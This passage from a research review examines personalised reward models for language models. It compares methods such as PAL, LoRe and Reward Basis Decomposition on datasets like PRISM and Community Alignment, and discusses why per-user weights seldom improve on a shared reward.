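The gain in the last row may not come entirely from user weights. The method also changes the training loss so that uncertain answers count for less. With the ordinary loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the shared reward. The method's lead over PAL was largest when each new user supplied only one reference pair. One choice can reveal little about a person's tastes, so some of that lead probably came from better shared features. Testing the same fitted model with the population's average weights would show how much.

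Gains are larger where users differ in simpler ways or many answers are available. On a set of summary comparisons with ten training users and about 2,100 answers from each, PAL predicted 87.0% of choices and LoRe 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for a shared reward. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this set as simple, binary and based on style. On PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated mixtures of reward models, variational reward factorisation raised accuracy from 90.4% to 95.3% in the most diverse setting.

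*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that meets a user's stated requirements for a question with a rejected response that avoids them. Personalised versions of an 8-billion-parameter model did well in two of the three subject areas. VPL, for example, scored 67.3% on lifestyle questions, compared with 57.5% for an ordinary reward model. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.9% on the same questions without information about the user. Human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general, so a model could do well without knowing personal tastes. The dataset has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a user's weights carry over from one question to another.

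### Better predictions don't always improve the text

Even a correct reward model helps only if developers can use it to produce better responses. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, which adds a reward score to the language model's own score for each possible next token. They measured how often the combined score ranked a person's preferred response above the rejected one.

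Reward-model accuracy predicted this measure poorly. Across methods on the summary data, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. LoRe was an exception, as its accuracy stayed at about 81% when its reward guided the language model. On PRISM, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

They also built a dataset called Pref-LaMP, which compares the titles that models write for researchers' abstracts with the researchers' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, a shared reward and LoRe produced titles with almost identical word overlap with the originals (45.96 and 45.97 on a 100-point scale), although the shared reward ranked titles with 85.0% accuracy and LoRe with 65.6%. Showing the language model examples of the person's earlier choices gave a higher overlap of 48.9.

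The rejected titles came from other papers on similar topics. A reward model could therefore rank titles well by how closely they fit the abstract, which wouldn't help a language model that already writes relevant titles. The weak link between ranking and writing may be due more to this task and the decoding method than to the user vectors. But because the link is weak, poor generated text isn't good evidence that a model has found the wrong features.

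### Why might individual weights add nothing?

Reward Basis Decomposition can find individual tastes when they are present, which rules out the simplest of several possible explanations for its null result on the real datasets. Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on 60 simulated users, with 240 pairs each. On one split, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while a user's own direction predicted 91%. Across four seeds, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points on average, compared with about zero on the real datasets.

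The test was easy, however, because the simulated users always chose the response with the higher reward, and it left out pairs on which they were nearly indifferent. Even so, the method matched only about half of the users to their own true preference direction and the rest to another user's, though it could still predict their choices well.

#### Too few answers

To test whether PRISM has enough data per person to reveal disagreements, Eldagla and colleagues divided its users into two groups and changed the embedding differences so that the groups had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, and the method assigned 99% of users to the right group. PRISM's data would therefore be enough to reveal a strong disagreement along one direction.

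The planted disagreement was very strong, though, at half the median length of an embedding difference. If embeddings varied evenly across their 4,096 directions, a typical difference along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total length, so the planted disagreement would be about 32 times as large. Increasing it another eightfold left accuracy at 83% but reduced the alignment between the fitted and planted feature spaces from 0.67 to 0.10.

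Real differences between people could be much weaker. Suppose a shared reward predicts 67% of choices correctly, and individual tastes typically shift a person's log-odds by 0.3 in either direction, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into a 57–43 one. Knowing every person's shift exactly would then raise accuracy by only about 0.8 percentage points.

In practice, the developers would have to estimate the shifts. A Community Alignment user has about 135 training pairs after Eldagla and colleagues set aside 40% for validation and testing. The table shows the gain from estimating a user's weights as accurately as those pairs allow, assuming the developers already know the features.

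| How individual tastes vary | Expected gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shifts known exactly | 0.8 points |
| Along one feature, 135 pairs per user | 0.6 points |
| Evenly along eight features, 135 pairs per user | 0.2 points |

A gain of 0.2 points would be about as large as the variation between fits, so the experiment could easily miss it. Real gains would be even smaller, because choosing one response out of four can produce three pairs, which carry less information than three separate choices.

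The developers would also have to learn the features. With 200 users and eight features, there are about 34,300 unknowns after allowing for the change of basis, but only about 27,000 training pairs, so even exact log-odds would not determine all eight features. With one feature there are about 4,300 unknowns, so the null result at rank 1 is stronger evidence against a single large disagreement. The results for people with more than 200 pairs also provide stronger evidence, but they still depend on features learned from the whole sample.

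#### Embeddings that miss individual tastes

None of these controls tests whether the embeddings contain what people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues computed the simulated users' choices from the embeddings and planted the PRISM signal in the embeddings, so both controls guarantee that the relevant information is there.

The Skywork embeddings come from a model trained to judge general quality, and training for a common score could discard details that matter only to some people. Similarly, Barreto and colleagues found that features from a pooled reward model gave new users no benefit.

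Methods that retrain the language model can learn new embeddings, so they partly test whether poor embeddings hide individual variation. Variational reward factorisation retrained the model and achieved a small gain on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues also adapted the language model during training, but every personalised method did worse than the shared reward. Poor embeddings may still hide some individual variation, but retraining hasn't consistently revealed it.

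#### The wrong kind of model

Fixed weights may also describe personal taste poorly. Someone might want short answers to factual questions and long ones about personal problems. If each person's preferences reverse between topics in a different way, a single vector per person could average to nearly zero. Each simulated user's weights were the same for every prompt, so the simulated control can't rule this out.

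In PRISM, the shared model can also capture some individual tastes. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different tastes may ask different questions. A model that learns to answer medical and religious questions differently then partly adapts to the people who ask them, even without being given their identities. Some differences between people would therefore be attributed to the population direction.

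Models that take a person's history directly as input can represent more complicated preferences. When Ryan and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter language model examples of each PRISM participant's earlier choices, its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 57.8%, still below the 63.5% of a reward model trained on everyone's choices. Examples from another participant might also have raised accuracy by showing the model what PRISM users generally prefer.

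*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a small network that combines a language model's representations of the query, the user's history and the response, with no separate weights for each user. On all nine datasets, it chose responses closer to the users' own writing than those chosen by general reward models. It also matched methods that learn from each user's labelled comparisons, where the two could be tested against each other. This suggests that a linear user vector isn't necessary for personalisation. But Ma and colleagues trained the network to favour overlap with text that users had written, so part of its advantage over general reward models came from training for the task. Shuffling the histories between users would show how much of the advantage depends on having the right user's history.

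#### Little stable variation

Finally, people may disagree less consistently than personalisation assumes. Their stated preferences seem stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written about their preferences two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still applied. But broad statements, such as wanting accurate and balanced answers, could remain true while people's choices between particular responses change from day to day.

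The answers seem to contain some information about individuals. Ryan and colleagues used a language model to write a description of each PRISM participant from their conversations and choices. Another model judged 56% of these descriptions a strong match for what the same person had said they wanted, compared with about 47% for a randomly chosen person. The topics people raised may account for some of this difference, so it doesn't establish that their choices were distinctive.

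The Community Alignment result makes it less likely that the explanation is similarity between candidate responses, since the responses in that dataset were meant to differ in values. But Eldagla and colleagues used only data from people who answered in English, which may have removed much of the variation between countries.

Real users may differ in weak but lasting ways, or in ways that depend on the topic, and the present controls can't distinguish either case from a lack of stable variation. The data include 2,582 response sets with at least ten raters, and asking some of those raters the same questions again would measure lasting disagreement without relying on embeddings or a fitted reward model.
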